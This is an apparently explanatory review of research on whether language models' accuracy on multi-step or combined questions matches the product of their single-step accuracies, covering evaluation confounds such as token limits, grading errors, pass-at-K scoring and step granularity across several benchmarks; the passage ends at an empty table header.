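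To measure the length of the reasoning on each question, the researchers labelled the questions Q01, Q02 and so on, and told the models to write a question's label whenever they turned to it. They could do this only for open models, whose full reasoning is visible. With k questions in a prompt, the reasoning per question was roughly kᵐ times as long as when the question was asked alone, and the median value of m was −0.54. At that median, a question gets about 55% of its usual reasoning in a prompt of three and 29% in a prompt of ten. Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the open models, shortened its reasoning much less, with a median m of −0.15, and kept about 71% in a prompt of ten.

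Questions that normally take long reasoning lost about the same proportion of it as those that take little, but their accuracy fell more. Li and colleagues infer that short solutions contain unnecessary reasoning and that long ones contain little of it. The length limit rarely caused the errors, since fewer than 1% of replies reached it in most of the sets.

A further experiment tested whether less reasoning is enough to lower accuracy. The researchers gave a model one question alone and cut off its reasoning at the length it had used for that question in a shared prompt. As in the shared prompt, accuracy fell most on long questions. The drop was larger, though, probably because stopping a model abruptly lowers accuracy more than letting it shorten its own reasoning. The experiment shows that lost reasoning can cause such a drop, but not that it accounts for all of the drop in the shared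 prompt.

Training also affects how much the shortening hurts accuracy. Li and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model, at three stages of training. The model shortened its reasoning by similar amounts at each stage, but lost much less accuracy after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers say they don't know what makes models shorten their reasoning.

Asking several questions in one prompt can also raise accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need a few common-sense inferences, accuracy was 2.4 points higher on average when models got six questions at once. The researchers suggest that models overthink such questions when they appear alone. An evaluator who multiplied single-question accuracies on StrategyQA could therefore find that models get both questions in a pair right more often than the product of those accuracies, even though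 this takes no skill at combining.

These results seem to conflict with Compositional GSM, where an unrelated problem in the prompt did little harm. The models in that test wrote short solutions to easy problems, so they may have had little reasoning to cut. The LoRe-Compo results may then mostly reflect models reasoning less, whereas Compositional GSM mainly found errors in using a result.

### When the test conditions dominate

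Liu and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on the LoRe-Compo pairs and report that, on average, the models answered both questions correctly in a single reply for 8.2% of pairs. Scores ranged from 2.0% for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The two answers shared a limit of 10,240 tokens, the same limit as for a single question.

Zhang and colleagues report MATH-500 scores for three of these models, also with a limit of 10,240 tokens. The table compares the squares of those scores with the results on pairs.

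| DeepSeek-R1-Distill model | Single questions (%) | Square (%) | Both right in one reply (%) | Both right in any of 32 replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 71.6 | 51.3 | 4.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 86.8 | 75.3 | 2.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-8B | 76.4 | 58.4 | 13.2 | 34.0 |

The results from Li and colleagues make it very hard to believe that the 7-billion-parameter model loses almost all its ability when it has to answer two questions, as the test by Liu and colleagues suggests at face value. With six MATH-500 questions per prompt and a limit of at least 131,072 tokens, the same model got 69.8% of the answers right. Even if its failures overlapped as little as possible, it must have got both answers right for at least 2 × 69.8 − 100, or about 40%, of the question pairs within those prompts. In Liu and colleagues' test, it solved only 32.4% of pairs, even when success in any of 128 replies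 counted.

The shared limit of 10,240 tokens probably isn't the main cause for this model. Li and colleagues found that it used an average of 2,383 tokens on a MATH-500 question asked alone, so two answers would usually fit. The limit would matter more for Qwen3 4B Thinking, which averaged 4,064 tokens per question. Two of its answers would take about 8,100 tokens on average, and many pairs would exceed the limit.

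Other conditions could also lower the scores. Liu and colleagues sent their prompts as plain text, without the markers that show a chat model where a user's message ends and its reply begins. Their program compared non-numerical answers as strings of characters, so it could reject a correct expression written in a different form. When it couldn't find separate answers to the two questions, it took the first two numbers after the reasoning, which might be part of the working rather than the answers. Liu and colleagues produced the scores for 32 and 128 replies themselves, but they credit the single-reply scores for the DeepSeek models to Zhang and colleagues, so those may come from a different set-up.

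Another result from the same study suggests that the cause is the set-up rather than composition. When four DeepSeek models, including the three in the table, received only the second question of each pair, they solved an average of 36.2%, even though success on any retained attempt counted. The average rose to 57.2% when the prompt also supplied an answer to the first question and had different instructions. The first answer does not help solve the second question, so changing the prompt made a difference of 21 points on questions that the models were answering one at a time.

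So the 8.2% average can't be used to estimate how often these models fail to handle two problems. Using it to test the product rule would also require single-question scores obtained with the same prompts, limits and marking program.

### Why success in any of several attempts doesn't multiply

Many benchmarks give a model K attempts and count a question as solved if any attempt is right. The product rule applies to single attempts. It fails for these scores even when successes on the two skills are independent and combining the skills adds no difficulty.

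If a model answers each of two questions correctly half the time and has two attempts, it solves each question alone with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The product of the two probabilities is 0.5625. When the questions come as a pair, the model must get both right in the same attempt. It does so with probability 0.25 on each attempt, so it solves the pair with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375.

The missing 12.5 points come from cases in which one attempt solves only the first question and the other attempt solves only the second. Separate tests give credit for both successes, but the pair needs them in the same reply. Liu and colleagues prove the general version. If a and b are single-attempt accuracies strictly between 0 and 1, then for K ≥ 2

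1 − (1 − ab)ᴷ < [1 − (1 − a)ᴷ] × [1 − (1 − b)ᴷ].

With both accuracies at 0.5, the difference grows to about 20 points at K = 4, then shrinks as the pair's score and the product both approach 1. For very hard questions, the pair's score is only about 1/K of the product. An evaluator who multiplied scores from eight attempts on such questions could therefore report that composition removes seven eighths of a model's ability, even though the model follows the product rule exactly on each attempt.

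The remedy is to estimate a and b from single attempts and put them into the left-hand side. This has to be done separately for each pair because success rates vary widely between pairs. GPT-OSS-120B solved 19.6% of the LoRe-Compo pairs in one attempt. If every pair had that chance of being solved, eight attempts would solve 83% of them, but the published figure for eight attempts is 36.8%. The two figures used different sampling settings, but much of the gap is probably because the model nearly always solves some pairs and almost never solves others. Averaging the scores from K attempts avoids the problem, since the average estimates single-attempt accuracy.

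### Conditions to hold equal

Token limits should be high enough that replies almost never reach them. Giving a pair twice the limit of a single question is fairer than giving it the same limit, but a model can still run out of space if one answer is unusually long. Evaluators can show how often this happens by publishing the share of replies cut off, separately for single questions and pairs. Reply lengths are also worth publishing, because a model may shorten its reasoning even when the limit is high.

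Single questions and pairs also need the same prompt format, including the same instructions, worked examples and chat markers. Li and colleagues treated a single question as a group of one and used the same template. Zhang and colleagues reworded their single-question prompts to match the pairs and found only small changes in how closely reasoning lengths added up, but they didn't publish the effect on accuracy. The most informative control for chains, from Compositional GSM, keeps both problems in the prompt but removes the second problem's dependence on the first.

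Answer extraction errors are more likely with pairs because the marking program has to find two answers and match each to its question. One DeepSeek model tested by Li and colleagues scored 81.5% on one-word factual questions asked singly and 28.6% when they were asked in groups of six, largely because it stopped following the answer format. Marking a sample of replies by hand would reveal an error of that size. Evaluators should use the same rules for equivalent answers in both tests and count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones.

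Single questions and pairs must get the same number of attempts. Eight replies per question are enough to estimate the average over 250 pairs, but they give only a rough estimate for any particular pair.

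## Testing question by question

Average scores can hide how a model fails, even when each step is exactly as hard alone as it is within the whole question. Suppose Models A and B each answer 100 two-step questions. Each model solves the first step 80 times, the second step 80 times and the whole question 64 times, so both fit the product rule exactly. Model A solves both steps on 64 questions and answers all 64, so it never fails to combine the steps. Model B fails both steps on the same 20 questions. It solves both steps on the other 80 but answers only 64 of them, so it fails to combine the steps a fifth of the time. To tell the models apart, an evaluator needs a record of which steps each model solved on which questions. The evaluator can then count how often each model solved both steps instead of assuming that the successes are independent.

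### Keeping only the reliable components

One right answer to a step may be luck. The evaluator therefore asks each step many times, keeps the questions whose steps the model nearly always solves, and then asks the model those questions in full. Even a model that solves a step in 8 of 8 attempts could have a true accuracy as low as 69%, at the usual 95% confidence, and two such steps would give a product of 47%. It takes about 30 right answers in a row to show that the accuracy is above 90%.

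The selected steps will also look more accurate than they are. A step with a true accuracy of 90% passes 8 of 8 attempts 43% of the time, so the steps with perfect records will include some that passed by luck. Measuring the selected steps on new attempts removes this bias.

Selecting questions with reliable components also limits how much the overlap between failures can matter. If two steps each succeed 95% of the time, both succeed between 90% and 95% of the time, however their failures overlap. A score of 70% on the composed questions would then be hard to explain without a failure to combine the steps. However, the selected questions may be easier or more familiar than the discarded ones.

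*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small example with 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all 20 first steps and all 20 second steps correctly, but only 12 of the whole questions. Two other small models also got nearly every step right, but only 11 and 12 of the whole questions. A typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, "Denmark".

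### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) named this kind of failure the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, according to Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). The gap is the share of questions for which a model answers both steps correctly but gets the whole question wrong.

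Researchers calculate that share in two ways. If a model solves both steps for 60 of 100 questions but gets the full question wrong for 24 of those 60, the gap is 24% of all questions, or 40% of the questions whose steps it solved. The 40% figure is closer to what people mean by a failure to combine steps, because it doesn't shrink when a model knows fewer facts.

Press and colleagues found that the gap did not close as models grew. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports the same for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which was trained at three sizes on facts about invented people. All three sizes recalled single facts correctly 93–94% of the time but answered 1% of two-step questions correctly.

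Newer and much larger models do better. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested models on four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. They measured the gap as the share of examples where a model solved every step but failed the composed question, out of all examples where it solved every step. This gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, though it did not improve between the two largest. Reasoning models had smaller gaps, with 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

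The prompts in the main test showed ten inputs with their final answers but did not name the task, so some failures may come from not identifying the task rather than from failing to combine two known steps. Across a wider set of 18 tasks, the share of examples on which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved every step did not correlate with the share on which it also solved the composed question, so the product rule would predict this model's scores poorly.

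Writing out the steps, as models did on MATH², makes a large difference. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning turned off. They correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions from memory, although they knew every fact. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. These models can combine facts given in the prompt, but they seem to have difficulty recalling one fact and immediately using it to recall another.

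### Facts that a model knows reliably

Yu and colleagues apply the procedure to historical dates. They ask each sub-question alone, and they also count a fact as stable only if the model gets it right in every wording, usually four. They turn randomness off, so they use rewordings instead of repeated attempts. The residual failure rate is the share of composed questions that pass both checks but that the model still answers incorrectly.

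Depending on the model, roughly 15% to 45% of the questions that passed the sub-question check contained a fact that failed the stability check. Leaving those questions in raised the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

For a set of short questions, the researchers used 113 facts that were stable in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, three open models of similar size. Each model answered 360 questions built from these facts. Qwen2.5-7B failed 39 of them (10.8%), Mistral-7B failed 60 (16.7%) and Qwen3-8B failed none. If the product rule held with a combination factor of 1, all three failure rates should have been close to zero. Before any correction for grading, the factor was about 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 for Mistral-7B.

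Because Qwen3-8B had a perfect score, the researchers wrote harder questions, with overlapping periods and several conditions to satisfy at once. On those that passed the checks, Qwen3-8B failed 3.4%, Mistral-7B 47.9% and Qwen2.5-7B 50.4%. But when the researchers mixed in scientific facts, Qwen3-8B failed 21 of 100 questions, close to the other models' 24–32%, so its advantage may be specific to dates.

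In this set, questions that needed more facts were much harder for every model. Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% of two-fact questions, 70% of four-fact questions and 81% of eight-fact ones. Qwen3-8B failed 0% of two-fact questions and 57% of four-fact ones.

Part of this rise may come from sorting, which the checks leave out. In one four-fact question, the model has to put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War in order. A model can recall all four dates and still sort them wrongly. In the four-fact group, Qwen3-8B failed 13 of 14 ranking questions but only 5 of 13 questions about which event came after another. Giving the model the dates and asking it to sort them would show whether sorting is the weak point.

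The prompt also allowed the model only one to four sentences of reasoning. With long reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell to between 19% and 29% in the groups with four or more facts, and the rate no longer rose with the number of facts. On ranking questions, it fell to 4%. So most of these failures came from the limit on what the model could write before answering, not from a fixed inability to combine facts.

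Smaller changes to the prompt also affected the answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered the same 122 questions under three different sets of instructions, and gave the same answer all three times to only 24 of them. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning or a format, the model declined to answer 46% of the questions, although it could recall every fact they needed.

Grading errors inflate the failure rates by an uncertain amount. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from the short and mixed sets and attributed 70 of them (28%) to scoring or formatting. If that share applied to Qwen2.5-7B's short questions, its failure rate on them would fall from 10.8% to about 8%. In a separate check, a person judged 225 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Gemini had accepted 56% of the answers that the person considered correct, but only 24% of such answers from Qwen2.5-7B. These figures exaggerate the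 problem because the sample deliberately included many borderline answers, but they are still a reason for some caution about the large differences between models.

### OracleLadder

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* applies a similar idea to competition mathematics, with a test called OracleLadder. For each of 354 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a roadmap, a short list of intermediate questions with their answers. Six models, with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, then tried each intermediate question alone and the whole problem at three levels of help:

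1. the problem with no help;
2. the problem with the roadmap;
3. the problem with the roadmap and the correct answer to every step in it.

Each model had eight attempts at each task, and one right answer was enough to pass. A problem falls into the composition gap if the model passes every step alone but fails all 24 attempts at the whole problem. The table shows the number of problems out of 354, and its third column is calculated from the published counts.

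| Model | Passed every step | Also failed the whole without help | Also failed with all help | Composition gap (%) | After removing flagged grading errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 306 | 236 | 171 | 48.3 | 36.7 |
| Same, trained with rewards for final answers | 296 | 208 | 155 | 43.8 | 32.5 |
| Same, trained with rewards for answers and steps | 314 | 226 | 167 | 47.2 | 36.4 |
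| GPT-OSS-20B | 306 | 165 | 118 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 268 | 230 | 171 | 48.3 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 264 | 156 | 125 | 35.3 | 25.4 |

The gap covers 33–48% of all problems, or 24–37% excluding the flagged grading errors. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B-Base have the same gap as a share of all problems, but Llama passed every step on fewer problems. Among the problems where each model passed every step, the gap is 64% for Llama and 56% for Qwen.

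These percentages don't measure the share of mathematics problems where models can solve the steps but not the whole. The researchers started with 2,000 problems and kept those where Qwen3-8B-Base had failed the full problem eight times but solved every step at least once. They then dropped problems with only one testable step. Problems chosen this way will show a large gap for Qwen3-8B-Base, and probably for similar models, whatever the cause.

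Without that selection, the gap almost vanished. The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-8B on problems from MATH-500 and the AIME, an American competition, this time keeping problems the model had failed as wholes, whether or not it could solve the steps. Only 0 of 35 problems from MATH-500 and 1 of 38 from the AIME fell in the composition gap. This was because the new roadmaps had about five steps instead of two and the model could rarely solve all of them, not because it had become better at combining steps.

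The classification therefore depends on how finely the roadmap divides a problem. When another model wrote longer roadmaps for 39 of the original problems, GPT-OSS-20B passed every step on 2 of them, compared with 35 with the shorter ones. None of the 12 problems that had been in its composition gap stayed there. A short roadmap can omit a difficult piece of mathematics between two easy steps, and failing at that piece then looks like a failure to combine the steps.

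The final step, which turns the intermediate results into the answer, was never tested alone. Testing it would have given the answer away. In one problem, Josef travels 60 km in an hour and a half, by train at 50 km/h and then by bike. His cycling distance v in kilometres and his speed r in km/h are whole numbers, and the question is how long he cycled. A roadmap can take the solver to (50 − r)(v + 15) = 750. The solver must then find the whole-number solutions and convert them to times of 30, 36 and 60 minutes. If the roadmap includes that step, the supplied answers contain the solution, but if it leaves the step out, a model that can't do it will seem unable to combine the other steps.

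### How a lenient pass mark creates a gap

Passing a step once in eight attempts doesn't mean that a model can do it reliably. Suppose a problem has four steps, the model solves each one 30% of the time, and successes are independent. The chance that it solves a given step at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. The chance that it does so for all four steps is 0.94⁴, or about 0.79.

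The model has to get all four steps right in the same attempt to solve the whole problem. If combining the steps adds no difficulty, the chance of this is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, and the model fails all eight attempts 94% of the time. On about 74% of such problems, the model would seem able to do every step, having solved each at least once in eight attempts, but would never solve the whole problem, even though the product rule holds exactly and the combination factor is 1. With two steps, which is closer to the average in OracleLadder, the figure is still 42%.

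A stricter pass mark largely removes the problem. If passing a step requires seven right answers out of eight, a model with 30% accuracy on that step passes about once in 800 tries, while a model with 95% accuracy passes 94% of the time. A model with 95% accuracy on each of four steps should get the whole question right 81% of the time, so eight failures in a row would be strong evidence of some other difficulty. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* reports that models solved 87–95% of the steps at least once, but in that figure a step solved once in eight attempts counts the same as one solved every time.

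The same randomness affects failures. When the researchers selected the 354 problems, Qwen3-8B-Base had failed each one eight times. In a later run with the same token limit, it solved 64 of them without help, though corrections to some reference answers may account for a few of those successes.

### What supplying the answers adds

A model given the correct answer to every step only has to combine those answers. In the four-step example, its success rate would rise from 0.8% to 100% if it always combined them correctly. If it still fails repeatedly, unreliable steps can't be the cause, so OracleLadder's composition gap is stronger evidence of difficulty combining steps than a simple comparison of scores on steps and whole questions.

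The help reduced the apparent gap. With the roadmap or the answers, each model solved between a fifth and just over a quarter of the problems it had failed without help despite passing every step. The content of the help mattered. The model trained with rewards for both answers and steps solved 96 problems without help, 78 with a roadmap for a different problem, 123 with the right roadmap and 140 with the answers as well. But DeepSeek-V3.1 and the model trained only on final answers solved slightly fewer problems with the answers than with the roadmap alone. For those two, errors in the listed steps can't have been the main obstacle.

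Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that the model trained on both answers and steps failed at every level. They classified 50 as having incomplete roadmaps, 26 as having faulty reference answers or other grading errors, and 18 as genuine failures to combine. The remaining 6 were too hard or had badly stated steps. They initially agreed on only 67 of the 100 and applied a rule to settle the rest.

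Most of the 18 genuine failures also disappeared on closer inspection. In a new run, the same model solved 11 of them at least once. The researchers then gave the 18 problems, with all the step answers, to a related version of Qwen3-8B and marked its replies by hand. That version solved 16 at least once, and GPT-OSS-20B solved all 18. Five of the problems had defective reference answers, including one that gave 4,884 as the largest palindrome of a certain kind when the correct answer was 49,894. On another problem, Qwen3-8B gave the right maximum and then the points where it occurs, but the marking program read only the last answer and so missed the maximum.

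One problem shows a convincing failure to combine two steps. Qwen3-8B solved each step in all eight attempts, but it still gave the wrong area every time when it was given both answers. GPT-OSS-20B, given the same answers, found the right area, 19/4, in six of eight attempts. Such failures exist, but the audit gives no reason to think they account for most of the 24–37%.

That corrected range is uncertain because it comes from an automated review by GPT-5.5, which flagged only 6 of the 20 problems in both reviews that the human reviewers had marked as grading errors. GPT-5.5 attributed nearly all the other problems to incomplete roadmaps, but it gave the same justification every time, so the researchers set those labels aside. The range therefore still includes both incomplete roadmaps and real failures to combine skills.

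### Finding the stage that fails

Testing the parts of a task separately is also useful outside mathematics. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models that take sound as input. Each recording contains two spoken questions, and the model must answer the one that matches a cue, such as a woman's voice. They also tested separately whether the models could recognise the cue in each clip, choose the matching clip, and answer the questions without choosing between them.

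The table gives results for maths questions with the speaker's gender as the cue. A language model read the answers. The product of the choosing and answering scores is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Recognises gender (%) | Chooses the right clip (%) | Answers the maths (%) | Product of choosing and answering (%) | Full task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.4 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 63.2 | 47.7 |
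| MiniCPM-o | 99.4 | 94.8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 93.3 |
| MiMo-Audio | 83.2 | 65.8 | 82.8 | 54.5 | 46.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 85.1 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 59.6 | 38.3 |

Qwen2.5-Omni nearly always recognises a speaker's gender but often fails to use it to choose a clip. It scores 35 points lower on the full task than on the maths alone. When the component scores are multiplied, choosing the wrong clip accounts for about 19 of those points, and 16 remain unexplained. For MiMo-Audio, it accounts for 28 of the 37 points lost. The researchers' headline figure, an average drop of 26.7 points across all the question-answering tests, compares the full task with answering alone, so it includes these errors in choosing a clip.

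MiniCPM-o scores 9 points above the product, possibly because the separate maths test required answers to both questions in a single reply, while the full task required only one. The model's result also depends heavily on how the answers are read, since the same replies scored 26% instead of 93% when a program accepted only answers inside the required tags. Across all the tests, MiniCPM-o followed the required format in 93% of its replies to the separate tasks and 55% of its replies to the full ones. Strict marking would have made this difference in formatting look like a large composition shortfall.

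When the cue was a background sound, the models chose the right clip less often as the sound grew fainter, and they increasingly chose by position instead. MiMo-Audio chose the first clip 76% of the time with the loudest background and 83% with the faintest, although the right clip was first as often as it was second. On the maths questions, telling the models to find the clip, recover its question and then answer raised MiMo-Audio's average score by 21 points but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's by 11.

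These scores are still averages over many recordings, so they can't show whether Qwen2.5-Omni's unexplained 16 points came from recordings where it had chosen the right clip and solved the same question in the separate tests. Matching the results recording by recording would show that, and also whether the recordings where it chooses the wrong clip have harder maths.

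## Testing longer combinations

Two-part questions are now a weak test of the product rule for strong models. If a model gets 98% of single questions right, the rule predicts 96% on pairs, which is barely distinguishable from 98% on a test set the size of MATH². With 20 parts per question, the rule predicts 0.98²⁰, or 67%, which is easy to distinguish from 98%.

Even small models now score in this range. *R-Horizon* (2025), a test that chains up to 16 maths problems, reports that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model scores 93.6% on MATH-500, and 96.8% after further training. Squaring 96.8% gives a predicted score of 93.7% on two problems combined, only 3 points lower.

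Small failures to combine skills also have a larger effect on longer questions. If each join between two parts fails 1% of the time, the model with 98% accuracy on each part loses about one point on two-part questions. A question with 20 parts has 19 joins, and failures at those joins lower the expected score from 67% to 55%.

Longer combinations also magnify errors in the measured single-question accuracy. If the 98% comes from 500 single questions, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 96.8% to 99.2%, so the predicted accuracy for 20 parts ranges from 52% to 86%. With 5,000 single questions, the predicted range narrows to 62–72%.

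### A straight line and two ways to bend it

The chance of getting k steps right is exactly the product of the chances of getting each step right when all the earlier ones were right. If each of those chances is p, the accuracy is pᵏ, and

ln(accuracy) = k × ln p.

If each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, accuracy falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale as steps are added. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to calculate how many steps a task can have before success falls to a chosen rate s, which is about ln s / ln p. A model with 98% accuracy per step falls to 50% after 34 steps, one with 99% after 69, and one with 99.9% after 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

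Log accuracy can fall in a straight line as the number of skills k grows, even when combining skills causes extra errors. If a model succeeds at each skill with probability p and at each join between skills with probability c, its accuracy is pᵏcᵏ⁻¹. The logarithm of this is also linear in k, but its slope is steeper than it would be if joins never failed. To detect these errors, an evaluator has to measure p separately and compare log p with the slope.

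The line bends down if steps become less reliable as the task goes on. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing each of the first ten steps and a 5% chance of failing each of the next ten. It completes 90% of ten-step tasks, which would suggest 82% for 20-step tasks, but it completes only 54% of them.

The line bends up when some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model gets every step right on half the questions, and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, which predicts a score of 36% on 20-step questions. It would actually score 56%, because it gets all of the easy half and 12% of the hard half right. On two-step questions, the difference is only a quarter of a percentage point, so a test using only two-step questions would miss it.

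This upward bend appears only if the steps within a question are similarly difficult. If each of the 20 steps were drawn at random from a pool of easy and hard skills, nearly every question would contain some of both, and the average score would be 36% after all. A test that repeats one operation 20 times can give a very different curve from a test that combines 20 different skills, even for the same model. The conjecture that Y ≈ Xᵏ concerns different skills, but most of the long tests repeat one operation.

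### Repeating one operation

*Faith and Fate* (2023), an early and widely cited study of how language models handle multi-step tasks, found that accuracy falls as the number of composed operations grows, according to *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026). Later tests show in more detail how accuracy declines.

The accuracy law that Zhang and colleagues proposed is the straight line above, with k as the number of elementary steps. To test part of it, they built LoRe-Mono, a set of 40 question templates in maths, science, language and code, each with 30 versions that repeat the same operation 1 to 30 times. One template, for example, repeatedly applies the same update rules to a small grid of numbers. For the eleven models, the rank correlation between the number of steps and the average log accuracy ranged from −0.868 to −0.981.

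A rank correlation measures only whether longer versions tend to have lower accuracy. It would be −1 if accuracy fell exponentially, but also if it fell by exactly one point per step, or barely fell until step 25 and then collapsed. The LoRe-Mono results show that accuracy falls fairly consistently with length, but they don't test whether the decline is exponential.

Some declines are far from exponential. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini solved 100% of algebra problems with up to four chained steps and none with five or more. If every step had the same failure rate, even a model that solved 90% of four-step problems should solve about 88% of five-step ones. A sudden change in what the problem requires, or in how the model tries to solve it, is a more plausible cause than the one *Beyond Accuracy* proposes, errors that multiply from step to step, because such errors would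 produce a gradual decline.

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of such cliffs in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning*. They argue that accuracy must fall once a question demands more information than a model can express in one reply. Their simplified formula limits accuracy to (C + 1)/β, where C is the capacity of the reply and β is the demand, both in bits. With a capacity of 200 bits, a demand of 402 bits would limit accuracy to 50%. However, they define demand as the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the question and its context are known. An algebra problem determines its own answer, so this uncertainty is zero and the limit has no effect.

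Sinha and colleagues studied long tasks in which the model is given the plan and all the facts. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, was almost perfect on the first turn but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

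The first turn is easier than the rest because it adds a number to zero, so it tests little more than the lookup. But the models also stayed nearly perfect for many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They did somewhat worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. This is good evidence that combining the operations itself caused errors, at least when models had to answer immediately.

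Sinha and colleagues also found that a model makes more mistakes when its earlier mistakes are visible in the conversation, an effect they call self-conditioning. They replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

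Self-conditioning doesn't lower scores below the product rule's prediction when a single mistake counts as failure, because it begins only after the first mistake. Suppose a model gets the first of two steps right 90% of the time, and the second right 90% of the time after a success but 50% after a failure. It gets both right 81% of the time, as the product rule predicts from 90% accuracy on each step. But its overall accuracy on the second step is 86%, so an evaluator who multiplied the accuracies measured within the task would predict 77%, which is too low. Self-conditioning does lower scores when the task gives credit for each step or lets the model recover from a mistake.

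With long reasoning switched on, however, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning before answering also let models handle far more additions in a single turn. The table shows the most additions each model could handle while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. The last two columns are calculated assuming a constant failure rate.

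| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied failures per step | Implied accuracy on two steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 | 99.98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 | 99.90 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 | 99.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 99.63 |

A two-step test would show no difference between these 2025 models. The implied rates are rough, because a model can correct a mistake in its reasoning before giving the total.

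### The same steps in a longer task

All these comparisons assume that a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this by giving Qwen3-8B 100 tasks of 48 steps and, separately, the first 24 steps of each. Each step multiplied the previous result by one given number and added another. The model attempted each version of each task eight times.

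The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. It did even worse on the second halves of the long tasks. If it had been as reliable there as on the first halves of the same tasks, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would have been about 50 percentage points higher. That calculation compares each task with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the result.

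Most of the effect on the first 24 steps seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In a later experiment, Zhao gave the model the lists for 48 steps but asked for only 24 results. Accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with shorter lists and the same request, although the prompt was only 144 tokens longer. Asking for 48 results made little further difference. Accuracy dropped more for a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, falling 31.5 points between 48-step and 96-step tasks. About half of that drop came from the longer lists.

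An evaluator who measured p on 24-step tasks would therefore predict too high a score for 48 steps. Much of the shortfall would come from the model having more numbers to keep track of, though it would look like a failure to combine skills.

### Combining different problems

*R-Horizon* comes closer to testing different skills, because it chains different MATH-500 problems. In an example made from competition problems, the first problem's answer is 809, and the second problem gives the length of a walk as that answer minus 805, or 4 hours. The original problem also used 4 hours, so chaining doesn't change the second problem's own difficulty. A chain counts as correct only if every answer is right.

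The 25 models tested generally scored below the product of their accuracies on the separate problems, and the gap grew as the chains got longer. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before and after three kinds of reinforcement learning. The third column is calculated from the second, which is only an approximate baseline because the chains used only the 257 problems with suitable whole numbers.

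| Further training | One problem (%) | Product for eight problems (%) | Chains of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 58.9 | 11.8 |
| Single problems | 95.6 | 69.8 | 8.4 |
| Chains of two | 95.4 | 68.6 | 21.4 |
| Chains of four | 94.6 | 64.1 | 50.6 |

All four versions score within 2 points of each other on single problems, but their scores on chains of eight range from 8% to 51%, so accuracy on one problem is not enough to predict accuracy on eight. Much of the original shortfall must have been a habit that training could change, since practice on chains of four removed most of it.

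Models rarely made errors in the arithmetic that links the problems. They mostly made mistakes within the problems or stopped before the last one, and they spent more of their reasoning on the early problems. Their scores on chains of unrelated problems were also below the product, though by less. As with the unrelated pairs in LoRe-Compo, how a model divides its effort seems to matter at least as much as whether it can use one result in another problem.

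Fang and colleagues test the prediction pᴺ directly on coding tasks, where N is the number of parts. In one kind of task, the model must fix up to three bugs in the same program. In another, it must complete a proof that a chain of functions behaves as specified. In a third, it must determine how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. The table gives the observed scores, with pᴺ in brackets.

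| Task and model | N = 1 (%) | N = 2 (%) | N = 3 (%) | N = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
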